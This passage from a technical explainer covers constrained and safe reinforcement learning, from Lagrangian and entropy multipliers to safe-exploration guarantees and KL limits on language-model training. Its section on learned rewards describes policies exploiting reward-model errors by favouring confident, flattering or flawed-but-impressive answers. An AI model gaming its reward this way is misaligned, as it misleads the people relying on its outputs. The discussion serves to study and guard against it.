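With c at 2 and λ at 0.5, the agent takes the risk 30 percent of the time instead of always, so a small error in λ causes only a small error in behaviour. Ramirez and colleagues treat this method as equivalent to adding a proportional term.

Researchers are still working on oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this method. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to supply the multiplier when each state needs a different one. The network can wrongly penalise safe places near a hazard. It can also lose the penalty for a real hazard when the policy changes, which makes the oscillation worse. The proposed remedy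 is again an augmented Lagrangian.

If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier λ keeps growing. This is a useful warning, but the penalty can outweigh the task reward, so some designers cap λ. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the cap by testing fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and choosing the largest at which agents keep more than 75 percent of the reward they earn with no penalty. The caps ranged from 1 to 30 across tasks, and the multiplier peaked, on average, between a quarter and a half of its cap. A multiplier that stayed at its cap would mean that the agent was probably still breaking the limit.

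### A floor under randomness

The same method can set the exploration balance directly. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for training robots, rewards the agent for entropy as well as for the task:

training reward = task reward + τ × entropy.

For a given τ, the best policy is the softmax rule applied to long-run values, so this τ is the familiar temperature. In the version that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, the designer sets a minimum average entropy H₀ instead of a temperature. The temperature then becomes the multiplier for that constraint:

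τ ← max(0, τ − η × (H − H₀))

where H is the policy's current average entropy. If the agent becomes too predictable, τ rises.

Suppose two actions have values of 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy floor is 0.5. An entropy of 0.5 means choosing the better action 80 percent of the time, which requires a τ of about 0.144. If the rewards become ten times larger, τ rises to 1.44 and brings the agent back to 80 percent, so the designer doesn't have to retune it. This multiplier is also easier to control than the one in the risk example, because the policy changes smoothly with τ rather than jumping from always choosing an action to never choosing it.

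The floor applies to the average randomness across the states the agent visits, so a robot can act almost predictably where one movement is clearly best and more randomly where several would do. But the floor doesn't fade as the agent learns, so the agent keeps losing some reward to randomness, much as ε-greedy does with a constant ε. When Haarnoja and colleagues tested a trained policy, they switched off the randomness and used the policy's average action.

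Automatic adjustment is particularly useful on a physical robot, where every extra training run takes time and risks damage. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018), a four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours, from roughly 400 attempts. It could then handle slopes and obstacles it had not met in training.

### Choosing a target the agent can reach

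The usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for a simulated cheetah with six motor commands. Entropy can be negative here because the actions are continuous. A policy that picks evenly from an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is below zero when w is less than 1. A target of −1 per dimension is equivalent to picking evenly from an interval of width e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If commands run from −1 to 1, that is 18 percent of the range.

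The rule depends on the units of the actions, however. *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) gives the example of an action limited to values between −0.005 and 0.005. Its highest possible entropy is ln 0.01, or about −4.6, so the agent can never reach a floor of −1. The temperature then grows without limit, the task reward stops mattering and the agent acts at random. The same would happen to an agent with two actions and a floor of 0.7, since its entropy can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

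Their solution is to place the target between the lowest entropy that makes sense for the task and the highest one possible:

H₀ = a × H_max + (1 − a) × H_min

with a between 0 and 1. Changing the units then moves the target along with the range of actions.

They also show that an entropy reward can draw an agent towards states just because they offer many choices. Suppose one route ends the task immediately, and another leads to a junction with n equally good exits. If both routes earn the same task reward and later rewards are not discounted, the agent takes the direct route with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the temperature. With 99 exits, that is 1 percent. Dividing the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there keeps the probability at one third for any number of exits.

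*Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (Ben You, 2023) makes another criticism, arguing that the standard value update wrongly leaves out H₀ and that, with the usual negative target, this may cause too little exploration. If τ is steady and the agent can't affect when an episode ends, the missing term shifts the value of every action equally, so it does not affect which actions the agent prefers. The omission could matter when a fall or a success ends the episode early. The paper's only experiment is a pendulum task with a single random seed and a positive target, so it is unclear how much the omission matters in practice.

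### An entropy budget for the whole trajectory

In *Mind Your Entropy*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the total entropy over a whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions. They object that soft actor-critic adjusts τ using only the randomness of the current step, and that it requires the same amount of randomness in every situation. The second complaint is overstated, because the floor applies to an average, but they are right that the ordinary update ignores how random the agent will be later.

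Their agent learns two separate values for each action, one for future task reward and one for future entropy. Neither includes τ, so a change in temperature doesn't alter the numbers the agent is trying to learn. The training program then adjusts τ until the discounted total of present and future entropy matches a budget:

budget = ρ × H₀ / (1 − γ).

Because H₀ is negative, a larger ρ means less randomness. For a simulated humanoid with 17 action dimensions, a γ of 0.99 and a ρ of 1, the budget is −1,700.

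The new algorithm, DSAC-E, had the best or equal-best score on all eight simulated control tasks, with gains of 7 to 22 percent over the next best on four of them. Zhan and colleagues removed its parts one at a time on the humanoid task:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Earlier algorithm (DSAC-T), ρ = 1 | 10,829 |
| Earlier algorithm, ρ = 20 | 11,455 |
| With separate values for reward and entropy | 11,786 |
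| With the trajectory budget as well (DSAC-E) | 12,542 |

More than a third of the total gain came from lowering the entropy target, which needs no new algorithm. Separating the values changed the result by about as much as results varied between runs, and each version had only five runs. The trajectory budget made the largest difference, but it requires choosing ρ, which Zhan and colleagues set to 20 for two tasks and 1 for the other six. Their theoretical argument shows only that a lower budget raises the upper limit on task reward, which doesn't guarantee that the agent will get more reward.

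### Letting the task reward set the novelty bonus

A novelty bonus also needs a weight, and a constraint on either exploration or task reward can set it. Caron and colleagues note that adding a weighted bonus is the penalty form of a constraint that requires a minimum amount of exploration. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) instead presents extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), which requires an agent that receives the bonus to earn as much task reward as the best agent that ignores it.

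Nobody knows in advance how much that best agent would earn, so EIPO trains two policies. The task policy learns from task reward alone and serves as the standard of comparison, while the exploring policy learns from

(1 + λ) × task reward + novelty bonus.

The multiplier changes according to

λ ← λ − η × (task reward of the exploring policy − task reward of the task policy).

If exploring lowers the task score, λ rises and the bonus counts for relatively less. Until one of the policies finds a reward, both earn zero, so λ does not rise and the agent is free to explore. In the earlier example of an agent that could earn 1 by finishing or 3 by wandering forever, finishing becomes the better choice once λ passes 2.

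Training both policies separately would take twice as much experience. EIPO avoids this by having the policies take turns collecting data and training both on it. Estimates based on the other policy's data are reliable only while the two policies behave similarly, so the algorithm limits how far an update can move them apart.

Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO on a map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where objects kept changing position. The moving objects distracted an agent with an ordinary bonus from random network distillation (RND). With EIPO, λ fell at first, levelled off when the agent found the goal, and then rose as it learned to go there.

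On 61 Atari games, EIPO with RND's bonus had a 0.65 chance of beating an agent trained on task reward alone, compared with 0.49 for ordinary RND. It also had a 0.59 chance of beating a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. The multiplier rose during training in most games but fell in some, so no single schedule could have matched it in all of them. Using two similar policies without the constraint did not produce this improvement, so the improvement seems to have come from the constraint.

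Most of EIPO's benefit came from avoiding harm in games where a bonus distracts the agent. In the games where RND already helped, EIPO scored 436 on average, against 427 for a version of RND with rescaled task rewards, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty. The gains were also less consistent with a different novelty bonus, perhaps because the starting value and step size of λ suited RND. The newer GowU avoids the conflict between bonus and task reward by exploring before it trains a policy.

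## Keeping a learner safe while it explores

A multiplier that limits damage rises only after the agent has caused too much damage. This hardly matters in a simulator, but the early damage may destroy a real robot. An agent often has to try an action to learn that it is dangerous. Suppose a designer wants to be 95 percent confident that a manoeuvre causes an accident less than once in a thousand tries. Establishing this by direct testing takes about 3,000 tries in a row without an accident. If the true rate is one in a thousand, that many tries cause three accidents on average.

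People explore safely by starting where mistakes do little harm. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who at first barely lets it leave the ground. At that height, the novice can land it safely by switching it off. An artificial agent that has to be safe from its first action also needs some prior knowledge, such as a safe place to start or a policy that someone already trusts.

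### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. This adds a cost for each action and a limit d on the total cost to an ordinary Markov decision process. If r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

among the policies for which the expected value of

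c₀ + γ × c₁ + γ² × c₂ + …

is at most d. The cost might be 1 for every collision with an obstacle. Because the limit is separate from the reward, the agent can't make up for too many collisions by finishing its task faster.

This definition restricts the policy the agent should end up with, but not how it behaves while learning, so safety claims differ in strength.

| Demand | What must hold | What it still allows |
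|---|---|---|
| Safe on average at the end | The final policy's expected cost is at most d | Any number of violations during training |
| Safe on average throughout training | Every policy the agent uses has an expected cost of at most d | Single episodes far above d |
| Safe at every step | No single step breaks the limit | Usually, a small chance that the guarantee fails |

If the limit on average cost is 25 per episode, an agent could meet it with nine episodes at zero cost and a tenth at 250. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, give an example in which any cost above zero is a violation. If the cost alternates between −1 and +1 for 100 episodes, the total is zero, although the agent broke the limit 50 times. They add up only the positive costs so that a cautious episode can't cancel a dangerous one.

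### Penalties and small policy updates

Lagrangian training is designed to produce a final policy that is safe on average. It is easy to use because it needs neither a safe starting policy nor a model of the environment, but it offers little protection while the multiplier is still low.

Constrained policy optimization, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every update within the cost limit. The algorithm uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of slightly different ones. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those with a predicted cost of at most d and a KL divergence from the current policy of at most D. It limits KL divergence because the predictions become unreliable for policies further from the current one.

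Even if the data are perfect, the new policy's true cost can exceed d by up to

√(2D) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the most that following the new policy for one step could change the expected cost in any state. With D at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, this comes to 1,400 × ε. That is a worst case, but it is far too loose to protect a robot. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, count both constrained policy optimization and Lagrangian training among the methods that don't ensure safety during learning.

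### Growing a region known to be safe

An agent that starts somewhere safe can work outwards. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of a rover on Mars, which can judge the ground properly only once it is there. Each place has a safety value that must be at least h. If that value can change by at most L per metre, a place m metres from one the rover has measured is safe when

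lowest plausible safety value at the measured place − L × m ≥ h.

If the lowest plausible value is 0.9, h is 0.5 and L is 0.1, everything within 4 metres is safe. If the rover drives to the edge of that circle and finds a value of at least 0.8 there, it can go another 3 metres. But if the true L is 0.2, the ground 4 metres from the start could have a value of only 0.1, and the rover might not survive the first trip.

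The rover can get stuck in a safe place if unsafe ground surrounds it. It therefore enters a new place only if it can get there through safe places and then return to the region it already knows. This means it can't reach safe ground beyond a ravine, however rewarding that ground is. Once the rover has learned enough about safety, it looks for the most rewarding policy inside the safe region. With high probability, it is guaranteed to stay safe at every step, assuming that moves have predictable results and that L is right.

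ActSafe, an agent developed by As and colleagues, grows a set of safe policies instead of safe places. It learns a model of the environment and tracks how wrong the model could be. A new policy joins the set if it is close enough to one already there. For example, if the old policy's safety penalty is at most 15 under the worst plausible model and the limit is 25, the new policy's differences from it may add at most 10.

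ActSafe first chooses the safe policies that lead to situations where its model's predictions are most uncertain, and later pursues reward. An agent that pursued reward from the start could get stuck, because it may need data from situations that look unrewarding to show that a better policy is safe. ActSafe's guarantee covers the expected cost of each episode, so it is weaker than Wachi and Sui's, but it doesn't require predictable moves.

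### Falling back on a trusted policy

Designers often have a policy that is safe but slow, perhaps from a simulator or from recorded data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let an agent explore for as long as such a policy could still keep the episode within its limit. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, checks whether

cost so far + worst-case cost of this action followed by the trusted policy < d

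with later costs discounted as usual. If the sum is too high, the trusted policy chooses the action instead. Suppose the limit is 25, the agent has already used up 18, and its next action followed by the trusted policy could cost up to 6 more. That makes 24, so the agent may go ahead. If the figure were 8, the trusted policy would take over.

The worst-case cost comes from a learned model, with a penalty added wherever the model is uncertain. As the agent collects data, the penalty shrinks and the agent can explore further before it has to hand over control.

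The agent plans inside this model. A simulated episode ends at the handover, and the agent receives the reward that the trusted policy can be relied on to earn from there. If that reward is 40 and a safe detour would earn 55, the agent learns to take the detour. A bonus for uncertain situations also leads it to collect data that could show that a better policy is safe, so it doesn't need a separate phase without reward.

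Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proofs assume smooth dynamics, a model whose error estimates are correct, and a trusted policy that is safe under every plausible version of the environment. From any state, the trusted policy must also cost no more than the best permitted policy would. This last condition is demanding because exploration can take the agent into situations where nobody has tested the trusted policy.

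*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E⁴)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) adds an escape policy to E³, the early algorithm that separates known from unknown states. In unknown states, the agent tries all actions equally often until it risks exceeding its cost budget, then returns to known states by the fastest route under the worst plausible model. With high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the budget throughout learning. But the proof assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other in a limited number of steps on average, so it doesn't cover a robot that can break permanently.

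### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any action that looks dangerous. Designers can add a shield to almost any learning algorithm, but the shield needs a model to predict which actions are dangerous, and it is only as reliable as that model.

Safety filters work in this way, and As and colleagues warn that they can make exploration arbitrarily bad. If a filter turns a robot back from every doorway it has no data on, the robot never collects the data that would show which doorways are safe. The filter prevents accidents, but the agent may never find a good policy.

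Moldovan and Abbeel show that judging actions one at a time can also be a mistake. Suppose a bridge has a 5 percent chance of collapsing under a robot at each crossing, and the designer wants at least an 80 percent chance of getting the robot back. That chance is 81 percent with two round trips but only 74 percent with three. A shield based only on the robot's current position must either allow every crossing or forbid them all. Whether a crossing is acceptable depends on the whole policy, including how often the robot has crossed before.

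### Guaranteeing a way home

Much of the theory of exploration assumes that an agent can eventually recover from any mistake. A helicopter that crashes can't, so Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as being able to return home. They suppose that someone may recall the agent at any moment. An exploration policy is safe at a level of, say, 0.8 if some return policy would then get the agent home with an average probability of at least 0.8. The average covers chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works.

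The agent must be able to pick its return policy without knowing which possible world is the real one. Suppose it knows that one of two paths leads home and the other ends in a pit, but not which one leads home. A way home exists, but the agent has only a 50 percent chance of choosing it.

Averaging the possible worlds into a single model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the way home is through a door that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all tries, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home, when its real chance is 50 percent.

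Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy reaches a given safety level is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. The agent plans with the averaged model, but each action carries a correction for uncertainty:

correction = sum, over the possible next states, of the average of min(0, P − p)

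where P is the next state's probability in one possible world and p is its probability in the averaged model. For the door, "open" and "still shut" contribute −0.25 each, so every try carries a correction of −0.5. If v is the corrected chance of getting home, then

v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × v

which gives v = 0. The real chance is 0.5, so the agent is too cautious, but it will never overestimate its chance of returning. When it knows all the probabilities, the correction is zero and the calculation is exact.

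The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest corrected chance of getting the agent back. It then picks the exploration policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus while meeting the stricter condition, and replans after every step. Moldovan and Abbeel ran it on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. Its guarantee covers only the agent's return, so a designer who also wants to protect people or property along the way needs another constraint.

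### What safety costs in learning speed

A safety limit can slow learning because the best permitted action may look unsafe until the agent has more data. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, measure this cost in a bandit problem where every round must be safe. Each action is a list of numbers x, and its expected loss is the weighted sum μ · x, with unknown weights μ. The same weights decide which actions are safe:

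μ · (B × x) ≤ c

where the designer knows B and c. A power company faces a similar problem when it tries out ways to manage demand and must never overload the grid.

The algorithm starts by taking random actions from a small set that is safe whatever the weights are. It then allows only actions that are safe under every plausible μ, and chooses among them optimistically, as UCB1 does. The amount of reward lost depends on the safety margin Δ, the distance between the best permitted action and the limit.

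If the margin Δ is above zero and the designer knows it, regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T × ln T. Apart from the logarithm, this is the best possible rate even without a safety limit. The random phase lasts for a number of rounds roughly proportional to ln T / Δ², so halving Δ makes the phase about four times as long.

If Δ is zero or unknown, the bound rises to T^(2/3) × ln T. When the best action lies exactly on the limit, the agent can approach it but never quite confirm that it is safe. After n random rounds, the agent knows the limit's position to within about 1/√n, so it has to stay about that far away and loses a similar amount per round. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total loss is about

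n + T / √n

which is smallest when n is proportional to T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. This is a bound for one algorithm, and Amani and colleagues leave open whether another could do better. In their simulations, a version that estimated the margin as it went and cut the random phase short had lower regret than one that assumed a margin of zero.

Some of the cost is unavoidable in tasks with many steps. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, study K episodes of H steps each, in which every step must be safe. They prove that, up to constants and logarithms, regret must be at least the larger of

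m × H × √K and H / Δ_c²

where m is the number of features that describe each move and Δ_c is a parameter that acts as a safety margin. Reducing Δ_c from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the second term a hundred times larger. With 10 features and 10,000 episodes, that term is the larger one only when Δ_c is below about 0.03. After a million episodes, Δ_c would have to be below 0.01. A thin margin therefore matters most in short training runs.

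Safety constraints can help an agent explore. In environments where an agent can get permanently stuck, agents using Moldovan and Abbeel's safe exploration method explored better than those using standard methods, because a stuck agent can't discover anything more.

### When a limit calls for bolder exploration

Caution about safety can leave an agent with so few permitted actions that it never finds the best safe policy. For example, if the best route passes through a junction that the agent hasn't yet confirmed to be safe, the agent can't take that route, even if it knows every other step perfectly. Shi and colleagues argue that the agent should make up for this restriction by being more optimistic about the actions that remain.

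Their algorithm therefore gives the agent a bonus for uncertain moves, and further bonuses for uncertainty about the steps before and after. The agent explores boldly, but only within the region it has confirmed to be safe. It must start with one safe route and know in advance which states each action could lead to.

Wei and colleagues make a riskier argument for agents that begin without knowing any safe action. Such an agent can't avoid breaking the limit at times, so they recommend that it try doubtful actions early and learn from the results. In each state, it picks the action with the highest

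optimistic value − Z × max(0, lowest plausible cost)

where a cost above zero is a violation. An action that might be safe carries no penalty until the evidence rules that out. Z rises with each violation, never falls, and is at least k in episode k, so the agent soon stops choosing actions it has found to be unsafe.

When costs follow a linear formula, total violation under this rule over K episodes grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors. Wei and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a slower rate in general. At this rate, running a hundred times as many episodes produces about ten times as much total violation, so the average per episode falls to about a tenth.

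On a simulated frozen lake, a 10-by-10 grid with hazards, where moves sometimes go sideways, an agent using the rule earned about as much reward as one that ignored the hazards, but ran into them much less. An agent with an ordinary multiplier learned little. Bold early exploration makes sense when violations are minor and repairable, such as a robot brushing against a padded wall. If a single violation could destroy the robot, the designer has to provide a safe start.

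### Violations measured in 2026

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports how often simulated robots exceeded a safety limit during training. In the CarButton task, a car must drive to the correct button while avoiding hazards. The table gives the share of training episodes that exceeded the limit, averaged over five runs.

| Task and learning algorithm | Standard multiplier | PID control | ADRC controller |
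|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton, PPO | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
| CarButton, TRPO | 74.2% | 69.0% | 53.3% |
| CarButton, TD3 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| CarCircle, PPO | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% |
| AntButton, PPO | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The disturbance-estimating ADRC controller nearly halved the violations on CarButton with PPO, but made no useful difference with TD3, an algorithm that learns from old data as well as new. On AntButton, where a four-legged robot replaces the car, hardly any episodes broke the limit under any controller. Violation rates are therefore a poor way to compare controllers unless the task and learning algorithm are the same.

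A policy whose average cost is exactly at the limit can exceed it in about half its episodes, so a violation rate of 50 percent doesn't by itself mean that the average was too high. On CarButton with PPO, however, the average cost did exceed the limit of 25. It was 84 under the standard multiplier and 34 under the ADRC controller. The ADRC controller also allows some early violations by design, because it lowers its target gradually from the agent's initial cost to the limit.

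Reducing violations can also reduce reward. In a task that limits the speed of a hopping robot, replacing PID control with the ADRC controller cut the violation rate from 40 to 17 percent with PPO, but reward fell by 15 percent. With TRPO, the violation rate fell from 39 to 1 percent and reward fell by 25 percent.

Final policies can look much safer than the training that produced them. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety methods, and PPO with no limit, on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode after training was below 25. PPO with a standard multiplier was safe in 23 of the 24 cases, although the same combination had broken the limit in nine out of ten training episodes on CarButton. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but an agent can do badly on one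 measure and well on the other.

That method also earned little reward. It had the highest reward among the safe policies in only 2 of the 24 cases. P3O, which raises a penalty when the agent breaks the limit, did so in 8 cases but was safe in only 17. No method was best overall. Agents that learned from camera images earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned a useful policy from images.

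Wendl and colleagues took policies trained in simulators with the wrong physics and let SOOPER improve them under the correct physics in five tasks. They recorded the highest cost at any point in training. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five tasks, and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so.

They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five training runs, the car's final reward was about twice that of the simulator-trained policy it started with, and its average cost stayed within the limit. This is good evidence that a trusted policy can make learning on real hardware practical. It is weaker evidence for the proof's assumptions, because the practical version estimates uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagree, and nothing guarantees that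 this estimate is right. The method also relies on resetting the car after each episode. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and guarantees for particular states as open problems.

### How to judge a safety claim

Anyone who claims that an agent "satisfies its constraint" needs to specify whether the constraint limits the average over an episode or every step. An average may be enough for wear on a motor. For collisions with people, the designer needs a limit on every step, because a low average can still include some collisions.

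If an agent will learn on real hardware, the record of constraint violations should start with its first action there and include episodes from before the algorithm stabilised. The share of episodes above the limit, the average excess and the worst single episode are all useful, because any one of them can look good while the others are bad. If the agent will learn only in a simulator, violations during training matter much less than the final policy's behaviour in the real environment.

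The assumptions behind a guarantee matter as much as the result. A proof that assumes the agent can always recover, for example, doesn't apply to a machine that can break. A designer can test a fallback policy from awkward starting positions, compare a model's uncertainty estimates with its actual errors, and check how quickly danger increases near the edge of the safe region.

Small experiments can mislead too. Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error on a final score was about 90 percent of the score with two training runs and 22 percent with five. On two tasks, the first three runs gave such similar scores by chance that the result looked more certain than it did after 20. The researchers tested each final policy on 128 episodes, which is enough to estimate an average cost but not to rule out rare accidents. Even if none of the 128 episodes had an accident, the true accident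 rate could still be about 2 percent.

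## Limiting how far a language model moves from its starting point

A language model usually starts reinforcement learning with a policy its developers already trust. They want to improve it without losing what it does well, so they limit how far it can move. One common limit applies to each update and another to the total distance from the starting point, and people often confuse the two.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

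A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability, and a program picks one at random according to these probabilities. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

In each round of training, the model writes several answers to a question, and each answer receives a reward. Training then makes the tokens in answers with above-average rewards more likely and those in answers with below-average rewards less likely. The reward may come from a check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution, or from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

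GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, scores each answer by its advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the six wrong answers has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

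### Limiting each update

Training programs often update a model several times using the same batch of answers. The batch is reliable evidence only about policies close to the one that generated it, a range called the trust region. Constrained policy optimization keeps the model within this range by capping KL divergence.

PPO uses a cheaper substitute. For each token, it maximises

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

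where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest permitted one. With ε at 0.2, a token from a good answer that had a probability of 0.10 adds to the objective until it reaches 0.12, and nothing beyond that. For a token from a bad answer, the incentive stops at 0.08. Clipping only removes the incentive to go further, so updates to other tokens can still carry the probability past the edge.

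This formula does not refer to the starting model. Every new batch resets ρ to 1, so a token whose probability rises 20 percent per batch can go from 0.001 to 0.85 in 37 batches. Clipping also affects how varied the model's answers remain, which the next section covers.

### Limiting the total distance

To limit total distance, developers keep a frozen copy of a trusted model, usually the starting one, as the reference policy. The training objective becomes

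average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where KL(policy, reference) is the average, over the policy's own answers, of ln(policy probability / reference probability). He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, distinguish the two jobs: the penalty guards against exploiting errors in the reward, while clipping keeps the updates stable.

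The best policy under this penalty has a simple form. If π(y), ref(y) and r(y) are the policy's probability, the reference's probability and the reward for answer y, the objective is the sum over all answers of

π(y) × [r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / ref(y))].

Since r(y) equals β × ln(exp(r(y) / β)), the bracket is the same as

−β × ln(π(y) / (ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β))).

Now let Z be the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all answers, and define

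π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z.

The objective then becomes β × ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the best policy is π*. This is the softmax rule with β as the temperature, except that it weights each answer by its probability under the reference instead of weighting all answers equally. If two answers earn the same reward and the reference makes one 100 times as likely as the other, the best policy does too.

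### An answer the limit permits but training never finds

Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 0.001 under the reference model and a reward of 1, and every other answer has a reward of 0. The best policy multiplies the odds of the correct answer by exp(1/β). When β is 0.5, this factor is about 7.4, and the correct answer's probability rises to only 0.7 percent. When β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability is 96 percent. The probability is 50 percent when β is about 0.145, so a modest change in β can determine whether the model learns the answer.

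But the model has to write the answer before it can receive a reward for it. A group of sixteen samples from the reference includes the correct answer only 1.6 percent of the time, and in the other 98.4 percent of groups every advantage is zero. If training returned to the question 100 times and the model had not changed, the chance of at least one success would rise to 80 percent. If the answer had a probability of one in a billion, those 1,600 samples would almost certainly miss it, even with a β small enough to permit it.

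If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the answer stays at zero under this penalty, because zero times any factor is zero. Language models normally give every token some probability, so in practice the obstacle is usually that an answer is too rare to sample.

*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) cites a theorem that this kind of training can't raise a correct answer's probability above a small threshold if it starts below it. The theorem assumes that answers below the threshold are too rare for sampling to detect. The formula for π* has no such threshold, so the theorem is mainly about exploration.

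### Why a learned reward needs a limit

A reward model only approximates what people want. It may overrate some answers, such as confident or flattering ones, and a policy that optimises it hard enough will find these errors. In the made-up case below, the reference policy gives ordinary answers 90 percent of the time, good ones 9.9 percent and flawed but impressive ones 0.1 percent. The learned rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and 2, in that order, but the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

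| β | KL divergence from reference | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated one large reward model as the true judge of a language model's output, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised the language model against the imitations. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its score from the imitation kept rising, while its score from the judge rose and then fell. These early measurements supported using a KL limit, although the judge was itself a model rather than a group of people.

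*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that a KL limit can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the learned reward overrates one in a trillion of the reference model's answers by a million. A policy that writes such an answer once in a thousand tries raises its average learned reward by 1,000. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02, and 99.9 percent of its answers are no better than before. If the chance of an error of size x fell as e^(−x) instead, writing answers overrated by a million just as often would require a KL divergence of about 1,000, so the penalty would grow with the gain in reward.

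Kwa and his co-authors searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so their objection is mainly a warning about future reward sources. But light tails alone don't protect the true reward. No reward in the table exceeds 2, yet the true reward collapses when β is small, because the answers with the largest errors are also the worst.

The newest evidence for a penalty is mixed when the reward comes from checking answers. Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Removing the penalty raised the reward during training, but average pass@1 on three tests fell from 26.6 to 25.8 percent and average pass@256 fell from 71.4 to 70.1 percent. They call this reward overfitting, but the differences are small compared with the variation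 between runs.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with and without its usual penalty on six maths tests. The penalty helped a 4-billion-parameter model on all six tests and hurt a 30-billion-parameter model on all six. It helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model on three and hurt it on the other three. Developers who can reliably check a model's answers should therefore test whether the penalty helps rather than assume they need it.

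### What GRPO's penalty does in practice

No program can add up every possible answer, so training estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. With u as a token's reference probability divided by its current probability, the two common estimates are

K1 = −ln u and K3 = u − 1 − ln u.

Both have the right average, and K3 is usually less noisy. GRPO subtracts β × K3 from its training objective and differentiates the result.

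*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating an estimate of the KL divergence doesn't give the intended gradient. Changing the policy also changes which answers it samples, and differentiating the estimate leaves out that effect. For a single choice, differentiating the K3 estimate follows the gradient of KL(reference, policy) instead of KL(policy, reference). Differentiating the K1 estimate gives a gradient that averages zero, so it adds noise without limiting how far the policy moves. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) also finds that GRPO's penalty amounts to KL(reference, policy).

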